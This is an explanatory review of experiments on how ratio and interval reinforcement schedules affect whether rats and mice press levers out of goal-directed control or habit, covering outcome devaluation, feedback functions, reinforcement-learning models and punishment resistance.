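# Reinforcement schedules, action-outcome contingency and goal-directed control

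## Goal-directed actions, habits and how they are told apart

Instrumental learning is learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour, which becomes more frequent when rewarded and less frequent when punished. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which of an animal's responses earn a reward. Psychologists have long known that schedules affect how fast an animal responds. Schedules also seem to affect whether it responds to get the reward or out of habit. One prominent explanation is that these two kinds of behaviour arise under different action-outcome contingencies, meaning different degrees to which the reward depends on what the animal does.

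Most of the evidence comes from one simple set-up. Researchers put a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever and, next to it, a recessed tray into which a machine drops food pellets. Some lever presses produce a pellet. The rat can press at any time without a signal, whether twice a minute or fifty times, so psychologists call the procedure "free-operant". A computer counts the presses. Once presses start producing pellets, the rat presses far more often.

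That increase has two possible explanations. The rat may have learned that pressing produces pellets, and press because it wants one. Alternatively, pellets may have followed pressing so often in this chamber that the chamber and the lever now trigger the press by themselves, whether or not the rat expects or wants a pellet. The rat would press a lot in either case. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a lecture, therefore treats "is this pressing habitual?" as a trick question, since nobody can tell from the pressing alone.

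### Stimulus-response links and beliefs about outcomes

The habit explanation goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes how Thorndike placed food in view outside cages that opened when the cat inside pulled a string, pressed a lever or pushed the door aside. At first the cats clawed and bit at everything. Over repeated trials they gradually stopped making useless movements and got out faster, but Thorndike saw no sign that they understood what opened the door. He concluded that reward works without the animal needing to understand why. His Law of Effect of 1911 (reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology) states that responses that bring satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation".

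The connection runs from the situation to the response, and psychologists call it a stimulus-response association. Reward strengthens the association but is not part of it, so the cat becomes ready to pull the string in that box without having learned anything about the food. In research on schedules, a "habit" is behaviour that a situation triggers because reward or repetition attached it to that situation, whatever the reward is worth now. In everyday use, the word covers almost anything a person does often.

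Edward Tolman, a psychologist who rejected this picture, held that animals act on expectations. In current terms, the animal also forms a response-outcome association, a link between the response and a representation of what it produces. An expectation isn't enough to produce action, though, because a rat could learn that the lever gives pellets and have no appetite for them. Goal-directed action therefore has two criteria, which Dolan and Dayan (2013) set out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequence, and the animal must want that consequence at the moment of choice. For Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, an action is goal-directed if it rests on a belief that the action brings about an outcome, a desire for that outcome, and a rational interaction between the two.

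"Belief" here means only an internal representation of a causal relation. Researchers attribute a belief to an animal based on what it does when they alter that relation or the value of the outcome.

Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail the criteria. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon for which a small visual stimulus had reliably signalled food, so that the bird pecked at it. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, lost its food, and eventually stopped pecking. Food now followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon with a correct belief about what its pecks did, and a desire for food, would have kept away from the stimulus. Here the very success of not pecking brought the pecking back. (Psychologists class such pecking as Pavlovian: a signal for food elicits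 it, regardless of what it achieves.)

### Outcome devaluation

The obvious way to test whether a desire drives an action is to remove the desire and see whether the action stops. Tolman's laboratory had tried a similar test. Blaisdell describes rats that ran a maze for bran mash on nine trials and on the tenth found sunflower seed, which they liked less. They ran more slowly on the eleventh trial, which suggests that they had been running for the mash.

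Blaisdell points out a flaw in that argument. The rats received the inferior food after responding, so the food could have changed their stimulus-response links in the way Thorndike described, with no expectation involved. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the reward's value without ever letting the changed reward follow the response.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with two kinds of food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, give the details of the pellets and the aversion training. The procedure ran as follows:

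1. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also received the other type free, whether they pressed or not. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated strictly within each session.
2. The experimenters took the lever away. They then let the rats eat one of the two types and made them ill afterwards, repeating this until the rats refused that pellet. For the experimental group it was the pellet they had earned. For the control group it was the free one.
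3. The lever came back, but pressing it now produced nothing. Psychologists call this an extinction test.
4. Finally, in reacquisition tests, the experimenters checked that the two groups had acquired equally strong aversions.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned pellet pressed less in the extinction test than rats with an aversion to the free pellet.

The test works only because it gives no reward. If the lever had delivered pellets, the experimental rats would have pressed it, received something disgusting and pressed less, and a rat acting purely from habit could do the same. Without pellets, the rats could rely only on having learned earlier that the lever produced pellets and, separately, that the pellets were now disgusting. They had never received a disgusting pellet for pressing the lever, so they had to combine these two pieces of knowledge to press less.

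The free pellet rules out some other explanations. A rat that has repeatedly been sick might press less because it feels weak, because it has gone off food in general, or because it associates the chamber with a food that now disgusts it. These explanations apply equally to the control rats, which had also been ill after eating a food they had encountered during training. The groups differed only in whether the food paired with illness was the one that pressing had produced. A stimulus-response link would be the same whether sugar or grain had strengthened it, so the difference in pressing means that the rats had learned which food the lever gave.

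Later experiments showed the same effect within individual animals. In a 1985 study by Colwill and Rescorla, which Blaisdell reviews, each rat learned two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for pellets. After the experimenters paired one of these foods with a mild toxin, the rats performed the action that had earned it less often but kept performing the other. The effect doesn't require illness. Balleine and Dickinson let rats feed freely for an hour on one of two flavoured solutions, and in the extinction test that followed, the rats pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

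The rats in the 1981 study did not stop pressing completely. In a passage that *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quotes, Dickinson later described the remaining presses as "impervious to outcome devaluation" and speculated that they were habitual. On this view, both processes can drive the same lever press at once, and calling an action goal-directed or habitual is shorthand for saying which one dominates. Lesion studies give this view some independent support. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the dorsomedial part of the rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes habits appear early, while damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral part leaves rats goal-directed even after long training.

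A fall in pressing is easier to interpret than the lack of one, for two reasons. Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that there is no established positive test for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look habitual.

### Why a habit cannot adjust in advance

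A stimulus-response link doesn't change while the rat acquires its aversion, because the lever is gone and the rat can't make presses that would be rewarded or punished. When the lever returns, the link triggers pressing as strongly as it did on the last day of training. Unrewarded presses then weaken the link, but at the same rate whether the rat now hates the earned pellet or still likes it.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward which actions to choose, puts this into numbers. A model-free learner stores, for each action, a running estimate Q of how much reward the action brings. After every attempt it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it actually received:

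Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received and η, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. (The full rule in *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for future rewards.) Suppose every press has earned a pellet worth 1, so Q is 1, and η is 0.1. Making the pellet worthless while the lever is absent leaves Q at 1. In the extinction test, each press brings r = 0, and Q falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten presses. Q falls identically for a learner whose pellet kept its value.

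A model-based learner stores the probability that a press yields a pellet separately from the pellet's current value, and multiplies the two when it has to choose. If the pellet's value drops to zero, the value of pressing also becomes zero before the learner presses again.

Rats that have been pressing out of habit quickly press less once an unpleasant outcome actually follows the press. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, attributes this to the return of goal-directed control rather than the gradual weakening of a link, and cites the finding that rats with a damaged or inactivated dorsomedial striatum adjust much more slowly.

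Researchers now usually equate goal-directed control with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning. Dolan and Dayan make this mapping, though they treat the two methods as the ends of a spectrum. The mapping is convenient but disputed. One objection is that a Q value estimates reward, whereas Thorndike's bond is only a tendency to respond. Another is that some learners fit neither category. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which stores a table of which situations tend to follow the present one, without the step-by-step model that would generate those predictions. A learner that combines this table with the current value of each situation could pass a devaluation test without being fully model-based. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, instead treat habits as sequences of actions that the animal selects and evaluates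 as one unit.

Perez and Dickinson argue that, since the first devaluation experiments with rats that could press a lever freely, it has looked unlikely that the strength of goal-directed control depends mainly on the probability that a response brings reward. This is the most important objection for schedules, and it applies to both the standard model-based account and older associative theories.

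### The early failures

Perez and Dickinson cite three reports of devaluing a rat's food that came before Adams and Dickinson's, by Morrison and Collyer in 1974, Holman in 1975 and Adams in 1980. They describe these early attempts as uniformly unsuccessful, because devaluing the food did not reduce the rats' lever-pressing. Those results supported Thorndike's view of lever-pressing, but in 1981 Adams and Dickinson ran a similar experiment and found that devaluation did reduce it.

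Perez and Dickinson point to the difference in schedules. The earlier studies had all used interval schedules, under which a pellet becomes available after some time and the next press delivers it. The 1981 study used a ratio schedule, under which each press has a set chance of producing a pellet. Pressing twice as fast on a ratio schedule doubles the number of pellets a rat earns in a given time, whereas a rat already pressing at a fair rate on an interval schedule gains almost nothing by pressing faster.

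Blaisdell instead attributes the failures to the experimenters not letting the rats encounter the food again after the devaluation treatment. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar solution in a single session and then received one injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. The others apparently had not yet learned that they now disliked it. Rescorla, however, obtained a devaluation effect after a single pairing without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues reconcile these results by the position of the response in the sequence. They argue that an action immediately before the food declines at once, while an action one step earlier declines only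 after the rat has tasted the food again.

Repeated pairings like those used in 1981 let a rat taste the food after its first bout of illness, so this explanation can also account for the positive result. Comparing experiments run years apart cannot show whether the schedule or the tasting made the difference. Separating the two requires rats that undergo the same devaluation and differ only in the schedule on which they learned to press the lever.

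## How ratio and interval schedules tie reward to responding

Ratio schedules, like the one in the 1981 study, and interval schedules, like those in the earlier failures, each have a regular and an irregular version:

- Fixed ratio (FR): a set number of presses earns a pellet. On FR20, every twentieth press does.
- Random ratio (RR): every press has the same chance of earning a pellet. On RR20 the chance is 1 in 20, so a rat may earn two pellets in a row or press 60 times for nothing.
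- Fixed interval (FI): the first press after a set time since the last pellet earns the next one.
- Random interval (RI): in each second there is a fixed chance that a pellet becomes available, and it then waits for the next press. On RI60 the chance is 1 in 60.

Many papers use variable ratio (VR) and variable interval (VI) schedules, in which the requirement varies unpredictably around an average. The random schedules are idealised forms of these.

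The psychologist B. F. Skinner devised the first interval schedule because he was running short of pellets. According to the reissue of Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), he had until then rewarded either every press or none. He began to reward only the first press made at least a minute after the last pellet, and to his amazement the number of presses went up.

In *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, Baum (2025) describes how animals on fixed schedules pause after each reward, and pause longer when the next one requires more work or more time. Once they start again, they respond much as they would on the corresponding variable schedule. Variable schedules therefore allow a cleaner comparison.

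Both types of schedule have counterparts in foraging. Perez and Dickinson liken a ratio schedule to a food source that doesn't run down, so each attempt has the same chance of success no matter how recent the last success was. An interval schedule is more like a flower that slowly replaces its nectar after a visitor drains it, so a bee gains very little by returning ten times in a minute. Baum's everyday example of an interval schedule is waiting for an expected email, where checking more often doesn't make it arrive sooner.

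### Feedback functions

A feedback function gives the reward rate that an animal would obtain at each response rate. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line:

Y = nB

Here B is presses per minute, Y is pellets per minute, and n is the chance that a press earns a pellet (1/20 on RR20).

For an interval schedule, a widely accepted form is:

Y = B/(tB + a)

Here t is the average interval in minutes, and a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. Researchers still debate the exact form, but they agree that the curve has to flatten. Baum writes the same function as Y = 1/(t + a/B), which makes it easier to see why. The average time between pellets is t, the time until a pellet becomes available, plus a/B, the time the pellet then waits for a press. If presses come at random moments, a is 1, and a rat pressing 30 times a minute collects an available pellet after 1/30 of a minute on average,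 or two seconds. If the rat presses in bouts with long gaps between them, a is larger, because pellets often wait through a gap. Pressing faster shortens the wait but doesn't change t, so the rat can never earn more than 1/t pellets a minute.

Take an RI60 schedule, with t = 1 and a = 1. A rat that presses 30 times a minute earns 30/31, or 0.97, pellets a minute, which comes to one pellet for every 31 presses. A ratio schedule with a chance of 1 in 31 would give this rat exactly the same. The two schedules come apart when the rat changes speed:

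| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, RI60 | Pellets per minute, ratio of 1 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 1.94 |

If the rat doubles its rate from 30 to 60 presses a minute, it gets twice as many pellets on the ratio schedule but only about one more pellet an hour on the interval schedule. The slope of each function at 30 presses a minute gives the extra pellets per additional press. It is 1/31 on the ratio schedule and a/(tB + a)², or 1/961, on the interval schedule. An experimenter can therefore match two rats, one on each schedule, on pellets per minute and pellets per press, but the rat on the ratio schedule will still gain far more by pressing faster.

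The flattening depends on the animal's response rate as well as the schedule. Below about 4.6 presses a minute, the RI60 curve is steeper than the 1-in-31 line. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, mice that were not food-restricted pressed more slowly than that, about 1.4 times a minute on a random-interval schedule. At that rate on an RI60, one more press a minute would bring in about 0.12 more pellets a minute, nearly four times what it would add on the ratio schedule. Very short intervals have a similar effect. Baum and Grace found that when pigeons worked on a two-second interval schedule, their feedback curve matched that of a schedule rewarding every peck, up to about 20 pecks a minute. Researchers therefore have to check the animal's own response rate before concluding that an interval schedule ties reward only loosely to responding.

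### Rewarded pauses

Interval schedules also differ from ratio schedules in rewarding animals for waiting. The longer a rat on an interval schedule pauses between responses (the inter-response time), the more likely it is that a pellet has become available. *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies* (Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues, 2016) gives this chance as 1 − e^(−τ/T), where τ is the pause and T the average interval. On an RI60 schedule, a press has about a 3% chance of earning a pellet after a two-second pause, 15% after ten seconds and 63% after a minute. On the 1-in-31 ratio schedule, the chance is about 3% however long the rat waits.

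Waiting longer between presses makes each press more likely to be rewarded but earns the rat less food overall. A rat that pressed exactly once a minute would be rewarded for 63% of its presses, but it would get only 0.63 pellets a minute instead of 0.97. (The best speed once effort is taken into account is a separate question, which bears on whether habits can be rational.) But if reward strengthens whatever the rat has just done, including the pause before the press, the rat slows down, because presses after long pauses are rewarded more often than presses after short ones.

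Pigeons, rats and people respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when experimenters match the reward rate or the chance of reward per response. This could be because interval schedules tend to reward responses that follow pauses. It could also be because the feedback function of interval schedules is flat, so responding faster earns little extra reward.

The psychologist J. R. Platt showed that the link between pauses and reward has its own effect on how fast birds peck. He first set the chance of reward for a key peck in proportion to the pause just before it, as an interval schedule roughly does. He then based the chance on the fifth pause back instead. The times between rewards stayed the same, but the birds consistently pecked faster, presumably because waiting before a peck no longer made that peck more likely to be rewarded. In *Reinforcement Rate and Interresponse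 Time Differentiation* (1976), Kuch and Platt similarly found that rewarding long pauses changed the average pause a great deal, while changing the reward rate had only a small effect.

### The regulated-probability interval schedule

Kuch and Platt also designed a schedule that keeps the flat feedback function and removes the reward for waiting. A computer records the animal's recent pauses and sets the chance of reward for the next press to

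P = D/(mT)

where D is the total length of the last m pauses and T is the average interval that the experimenter wants between rewards. Since D/m is the animal's recent average pause, P is that average divided by T.

Suppose T is 60 seconds and a rat presses every two seconds. Each press then has a 1-in-30 chance of reward, and the rat earns an average of one pellet a minute. If it speeds up to one press a second, the chance drops to 1 in 60, and it still earns one pellet a minute. With m at 50, if the rat pressing every two seconds pauses for a minute, the chance of reward for its next press rises only from 3.3% to 5.3%. On an ordinary RI60 schedule, the chance after the same pause would be 63%.

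If animals respond more slowly on interval schedules only because pauses are rewarded, they should respond as fast on this regulated schedule as on a ratio schedule. If the flat feedback function also slows them, they should still respond faster on the ratio schedule.

Experiments with rats have supported both answers. In 1990 Dawson and Dickinson trained three trios of rats to pull a chain. They set the interval schedules in each trio to match the reward rate that the ratio rat had obtained, a procedure known as yoking. The ratio rats pulled fastest, followed by the regulated-interval rats and then the ordinary interval rats, so both factors seemed to matter. In 2008, however, Tanno and Sakagami trained four rats to press a lever on all three schedules and found similar response rates on the ratio and regulated-interval schedules, but lower rates on the ordinary interval schedule.

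Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, repeated the comparison in 36 rats. Twelve pressed on RR20, and twelve on a regulated-probability interval schedule yoked to the same reward rate. After ten sessions, the two groups did not detectably differ. The other twelve started on the richer RR10 schedule, where they pressed faster than the RR20 rats. They then moved to an ordinary interval schedule with the RR20 rats' reward rate and ended up pressing more slowly than both other groups. Their history of fast pressing, if anything, makes this result more convincing. However, the analysis counts each rat's last three sessions as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are, and the difference between the two interval groups was already modest (p = 0.03).

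Pérez and colleagues think the ratio rats did no better than the regulated ones because, by the end of training, all the rats pressed so steadily that they rarely experienced what happened when they changed speed. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate rises steeply with the pressing rate, but this can't influence a rat whose pressing rate never changes. This idea draws on a correlational law of effect that Baum proposed in 1973, and it is central to the theory of goal-directed action that Dickinson built on that law.

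Reed took the opposite approach, using an interval schedule with an added ratio-like feedback function, so that faster pressing brought more food. Pérez and colleagues report that in his 2006 study rats pressed about as fast on this schedule as on a ratio schedule, but only when a stiff lever kept them slow. When the lever was easy to press, they pressed faster on the ratio schedule. Yet in *Response Rate and Sensitivity to the Molar Feedback Function* (2007), Reed found that it was at low response rates that rewarded pauses largely determined how fast rats pressed. These two results are hard to reconcile, and response speed alone evidently doesn't determine when the feedback function matters.

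Experiments with people support the feedback function more clearly. Perez and colleagues had students press a space bar to put coins into on-screen dispensers that released M&Ms. Each coin had an 8% chance of producing a reward in both the ratio and regulated-interval dispensers. When the students used one dispenser at a time, they pressed at similar rates on both, perhaps because pressing a space bar takes so little effort. But when they could choose between the two, they put more coins into the ratio dispenser. In a later experiment, reported in *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate*, Pérez (2020) found that people responded faster on ratio schedules whether he matched the chance of reward or the reward rate. Response rates did not differ between two kinds of interval schedule that had different chances of reward but an equally weak link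 between response rate and reward rate.

Rats and birds respond more slowly when a schedule rewards pauses between responses. The feedback function probably also influences people, but nobody has reliably shown that it changes how fast a rat presses once pauses no longer affect reward.

### Baum's molar account

Baum thinks the debate about pauses rests on a mistaken premise. He argues that the pause explanation wrongly predicts extremely low response rates on interval schedules and fails to explain why ratio rates are so high. He takes a "molar" view, which treats behaviour as activities that extend over time, rather than a "molecular" view, which focuses on separate responses and the rewards that closely follow them.

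In his model, food induces the activity that produces it, so the two form a loop. Pecking competes for time with a pigeon's other activities, such as grooming and resting. Each rate of pecking needs a certain rate of food to sustain it. The pigeon pecks more if it gets food faster than that and less if it gets food more slowly, until its pecking produces food at just the rate needed to sustain it.

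The shape of the feedback function then determines whether pecking increases or dies out. On a generous ratio schedule, more pecking brings proportionally more food, which induces more pecking, until other activities leave no more time for it. On a very lean ratio schedule, the pigeon gets too little food to sustain its pecking, so it slows down, gets even less, and eventually stops. Experimenters have seen this collapse since the 1950s and call it ratio strain. On an interval schedule, a pigeon that slows down loses hardly any food at first, and the curve becomes steep when pecking is very slow, which halts the decline. In Baum's simulations, pecking survives on a ratio schedule that requires an average of 320 pecks per reward and on an interval schedule that offers food only every 16 minutes, but dies out when the ratio requirement is 640.

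This is a good explanation of ratio strain, but it doesn't yet explain why pigeons peck faster on a ratio schedule at the same food rate. The model's equation for the settled response rate is

B = K/(1 + cr^(−S))

where r is the food rate, c and S describe how strongly food induces pecking relative to other activities, and K is the rate the bird would reach if it pecked all the time. The slope of the feedback function doesn't appear in it. At equal food rates, then, a difference in speed has to come from one of the constants, and Baum puts it down to K, which he sets at 200 for ratio schedules and 100 for interval schedules.

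Baum argues that pigeons move differently on the two schedules. On interval schedules they peck with a full back-and-forth movement of the head. On ratio schedules they flick, swipe or nibble at the key, which operates the switch more often in the same time. He argues that the curves for the two schedules would coincide if experimenters measured time spent at the key instead of counting switch operations. A pigeon on a ratio schedule might therefore register more pecks because of how it moves, without spending more time at the key than a pigeon on an interval schedule.

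Baum's model doesn't derive this possibility. He says that the schedules select the different movements, and then enters the doubled K by hand. Platt's result is also awkward for him, because those birds sped up although their rewards came at the same intervals as before. Baum would have to say that they, too, had changed how they pecked. His data all come from pigeons, and he leaves open whether the model applies to other species.

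### Response speed and goal-directed control

We can't tell from any of these explanations of speed whether an animal is pressing for the food or out of habit. A purely habitual rat could press faster on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule just because the interval schedule strengthens long pauses. Speed also changes for reasons unrelated to what the animal knows about the lever. In the mouse experiment, strong food restriction raised pressing from 1.4 to 9.2 presses a minute on the interval schedule and from 1.7 to 16.3 on the ratio schedule.

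Rewarding pauses might cause habits as well as slow pressing, if it somehow kept rats from learning what the lever produces. Perez and Dickinson think this unlikely because of an experiment that Kosaki and Dickinson published in 2010. Two groups of rats pressed on the same kind of interval schedule, which should have rewarded long pauses equally in both. Rats trained with a choice of two levers pressed less for a food after it was devalued, while rats trained with only one lever did not. If rewarded pauses produced habits, both groups should have kept pressing.

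## Ratio training and interval training compared by outcome devaluation

In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams made the comparison missing from the earlier experiments. They trained some rats on a ratio schedule and others on an interval schedule, then made half of each group ill after eating the pellets. If the schedule mattered, the resulting aversion to the pellets should have reduced lever-pressing more in one group than in the other.

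Rats press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Two rats that press at different speeds can get the same number of pellets per minute or the same number per press, but not both. The experimenters therefore made the comparison twice, as Perez and Dickinson describe.

In one comparison, each rat on a ratio schedule had a partner on an interval schedule, and the ratio was set so that the same share of presses produced food as for the partner. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed less and the interval rats did not. The chance of reward per press cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both groups. If the rats had stored only this chance and multiplied it by the pellet's current value, both groups would have reduced their pressing equally.

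There is another possible explanation, though. Suppose, for illustration, that ratio rats press 40 times a minute and interval rats 20 times, and that one press in 20 produces a pellet for both. The ratio rats then get two pellets a minute and the interval rats only one. Perhaps rats learn better what a lever does when it gives them food more often.

The other comparison removed this problem by matching pellets per minute. This time the experimenters set the interval schedule so that rats on it got pellets at the same rate as the ratio rats. In the illustration, both groups now get two pellets a minute, but the interval rats press more slowly and need only ten presses for each pellet, while the ratio rats need 20. Again, only the ratio rats pressed less after devaluation, even though a smaller share of their presses had earned a pellet. If goal-directed control grew with the chance that a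 press is rewarded, the interval rats should have been more goal-directed.

### Why two sources of pressing might add up

The ratio rats whose outcome was devalued kept pressing. In the comparison with matched reward probability, their pressing fell to a level that did not differ from that of the interval rats. Perez and Dickinson take this as evidence that habit and goal-directed control add together.

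Reward followed the same share of presses in both groups, so on Thorndike's view both should have had equally strong habits. Devaluation left the interval rats' pressing unchanged, so their pressing rate shows how much the habit produces by itself. The ratio rats had the same habit plus a goal-directed contribution. Devaluation removed that contribution, and their pressing fell to the interval rats' level. If only one process could control pressing at a time, a ratio rat under goal-directed control should have almost stopped pressing once the pellets disgusted it.

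This argument rests on a single similarity between two groups, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two levels are equal. The rats would also have kept pressing if they still had some appetite for the pellets. It is also doubtful that the two groups had equally strong habits. In Perez and Dickinson's own model, a reward strengthens a habit less if the goal-directed system already predicts it, so the ratio rats should have had somewhat weaker habits than the interval rats.

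### The same mouse under both schedules

Gremel and Costa, in *Orbitofrontal and striatal circuits dynamically encode the shift* (2013), trained every mouse on both schedules, so one group could not happen to contain more habit-prone animals than the other. Ten mice pressed the same lever, in the same position, for the same food in two settings with different contextual cues, one with a ratio schedule and the other with an interval schedule. Every press earned food for the first three days. The mice then had two days on RR10 and RI30, followed by four days on RR20 and RI60. They pressed slightly more on the ratio schedule, but earned rewards at a similar rate on both.

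Before the test, the mice ate their fill of either the food they had earned or a different food they normally got in the home cage. They could then press the lever for five minutes in each setting, without rewards. Filling up on the earned food reduced lever-pressing in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. It reduced how often the mice put their heads into the food port in both settings, so they evidently wanted the food less even in the interval setting.

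In both the ratio and interval settings, a mouse could learn that the lever gave a particular food. Oddly, it didn't use that knowledge in the interval setting. Perhaps what it had learned about the lever was specific to the setting. Alternatively, it may have had the knowledge in both settings, but habit controlled its behavior in the interval setting.

In Gremel and Costa's lesion experiments, as in the earlier work with rats, damage to the dorsomedial striatum made mice insensitive to devaluation, while mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less after devaluation. Both results held in both settings. Mice can therefore learn what a lever produces on an interval schedule. But the dorsolateral damage was done before training, so those mice might have learned more about the outcome than intact mice do. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain,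 also made mice insensitive to devaluation in both settings.

### Two levers and two foods

Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, went back to separate groups, with 12 mice on ratio schedules and 11 on interval schedules. Each mouse learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets, in separate sessions. For six days, every press earned a pellet. The schedules then became leaner over four days, from RR5 or RI15 to RR20 or RI60, and stayed at that level for ten more days. The groups did not detectably differ in how fast they pressed, so a difference in the devaluation test would be hard to attribute to pressing speed.

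For the test, each mouse ate one type of pellet freely for an hour and then had ten minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered pellets. The ratio mice pressed the lever that had given that type of pellet less than the other lever. The interval mice showed no reliable difference in pressing between the levers.

However, Wiltgen and colleagues tested each group separately and did not report whether the groups differed from each other. The effect of devaluation gave F = 8.3 in the ratio mice and F = 2.2 in the interval mice. With 11 mice in each analysis, the smaller value corresponds to an effect about half as large relative to the variation between mice. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the ratio mice were goal-directed, but much weaker evidence that the interval mice were less goal-directed.

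The groups differed more clearly in another test. The experimenters paired sounds with the pellets while the levers were absent, and later played the sounds while the mice could press. The sounds increased pressing more in the interval mice, even on the lever that had produced the other type of pellet. One would expect this if their pressing depended more on the situation and less on a particular outcome.

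### How large and how reliable the difference is

The difference between schedules is probably real, since it has appeared in rats and mice, after devaluation by illness and by satiety, and with nose-poking as well as lever-pressing. In *External globus pallidus input to the dorsal striatum regulates habitual seeking behavior* (2023), mice poked their noses into a hole for sugar solution, and only the ratio-trained mice poked less after devaluation. In *Habit Formation after Random Interval Training* (2016), ratio-trained mice also pressed a lever markedly less after devaluation.

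Both studies used the schedules to produce goal-directed and habitual animals for brain research. Such studies may make the method look more reliable than it is, because researchers who need a habitual group and fail to get one have less reason to publish.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In Gremel and Costa's first ten mice, the test of whether devaluation had a greater effect in the ratio setting gave F = 4.51, just above the usual significance threshold of 4.41. The difference was about 0.95 standard deviations, which is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.9. The analysis also treated the two settings as if they contained different mice, so it did not use a major advantage of the design, that each mouse could be compared with itself. Three other groups of mice in the study, all with intact brain circuits, showed the same pattern, though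 the result in one group was not statistically significant.

*Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* (2023) did not find this difference between ratio and interval training. The experimenters first showed that the standard schedules can be poorly matched. Mice on RR20 made 24.8 presses per reward, against 5.1 on RI60. The two schedules give rewards at equal rates only if a mouse presses about 20 times a minute, and these mice pressed only two or three times.

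The experimenters then trained new mice on ratio schedules that required about as many presses per reward as interval mice had made, about five for mildly food-restricted mice and nine for hungrier ones. After a week of training, 41 mice took the devaluation test twice, once after an hour of free access to the sugar solution they had earned and once after an hour with ordinary chow. The schedule did not detectably change the effect of devaluation on pressing (p = 0.28). Test order had a much larger effect on pressing. Mice pressed less in the second test whichever food they had just eaten, presumably because they had learned in the first that pressing no longer produced reward.

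Neither group was sensitive to devaluation, so this doesn't show that interval mice are as goal-directed as ratio mice. The ratio mice even pressed slightly more after sugar than after chow (6.4 against 4.9 times a minute in the mildly restricted group, and 10.8 against 9.2 in the hungrier one). The chow may also have reduced the mice's hunger, which would have hidden an effect of devaluing the sugar.

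Slow pressing doesn't fully explain the result. At nine presses a minute, one extra press a minute would still have earned about 11 times as much extra sugar on the ratio schedule as on an RI60 schedule, assuming presses came at random moments. The hungrier mice therefore faced very different feedback functions, but the experiment still produced no difference. The training was about as long as Gremel and Costa's, so fairly small changes in procedure can seemingly eliminate the effect.

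Interval training does not always produce a habit. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues report that rats remained goal-directed after 15 sessions, most of them on interval schedules averaging 90 seconds.

### Punishment for seeking cocaine

If interval training made animals less sensitive to consequences in general, it should also make them harder to deter with punishment. Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, tested this in 72 male and 48 female rats. The rats pressed a "seeking" lever on either RR20 or RI60 to gain access to a second lever, which delivered intravenous cocaine when pressed once. After weeks of training, the rats were tested for four days with a brief footshock on a random third of trials, delivered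 when they completed the seeking requirement. They could still take the cocaine on those trials.

The interval rats completed more trials under punishment, relative to their own earlier level, than the ratio rats did. The difference was clear in males (p = 0.0002) and less so in females (p = 0.02). But presses on the seeking lever fell by a similar proportion on both schedules.

The feedback function could explain why these two measures give different results. Suppose a rat slows from 20 presses a minute to 10. On RR20, the average time to complete the seeking requirement doubles from one minute to two. On RI60, it increases only from about 63 seconds to 66. Rats on the two schedules can therefore be equally deterred from pressing but complete very different numbers of trials.

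Jones and colleagues accept that this explains the gap between presses and trials, but deny that it explains the greater resistance to punishment. They point out that a rat's pressing rate before punishment did not predict how resistant it was. If resistance came only from the flat part of the curve, the fastest rats should have looked the most resistant. This check is useful but doesn't remove the problem that the ratio and interval rats reduced their pressing equally. A better argument for real resistance is that male interval rats completed more trials and so received more shocks, yet their pressing fell no further than the ratio males' did.

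The findings for food were less consistent. In 33 male and 22 female rats working for pellets, the schedule had no reliable overall effect on how well the rats maintained their reward rate under punishment. Interval females were more resistant on the fourth day, but interval males reduced their pressing more than ratio males did, the opposite of what the habit explanation would imply. An earlier, smaller study from the same laboratory found no difference between the schedules in resistance to punishment when cocaine was the reward.

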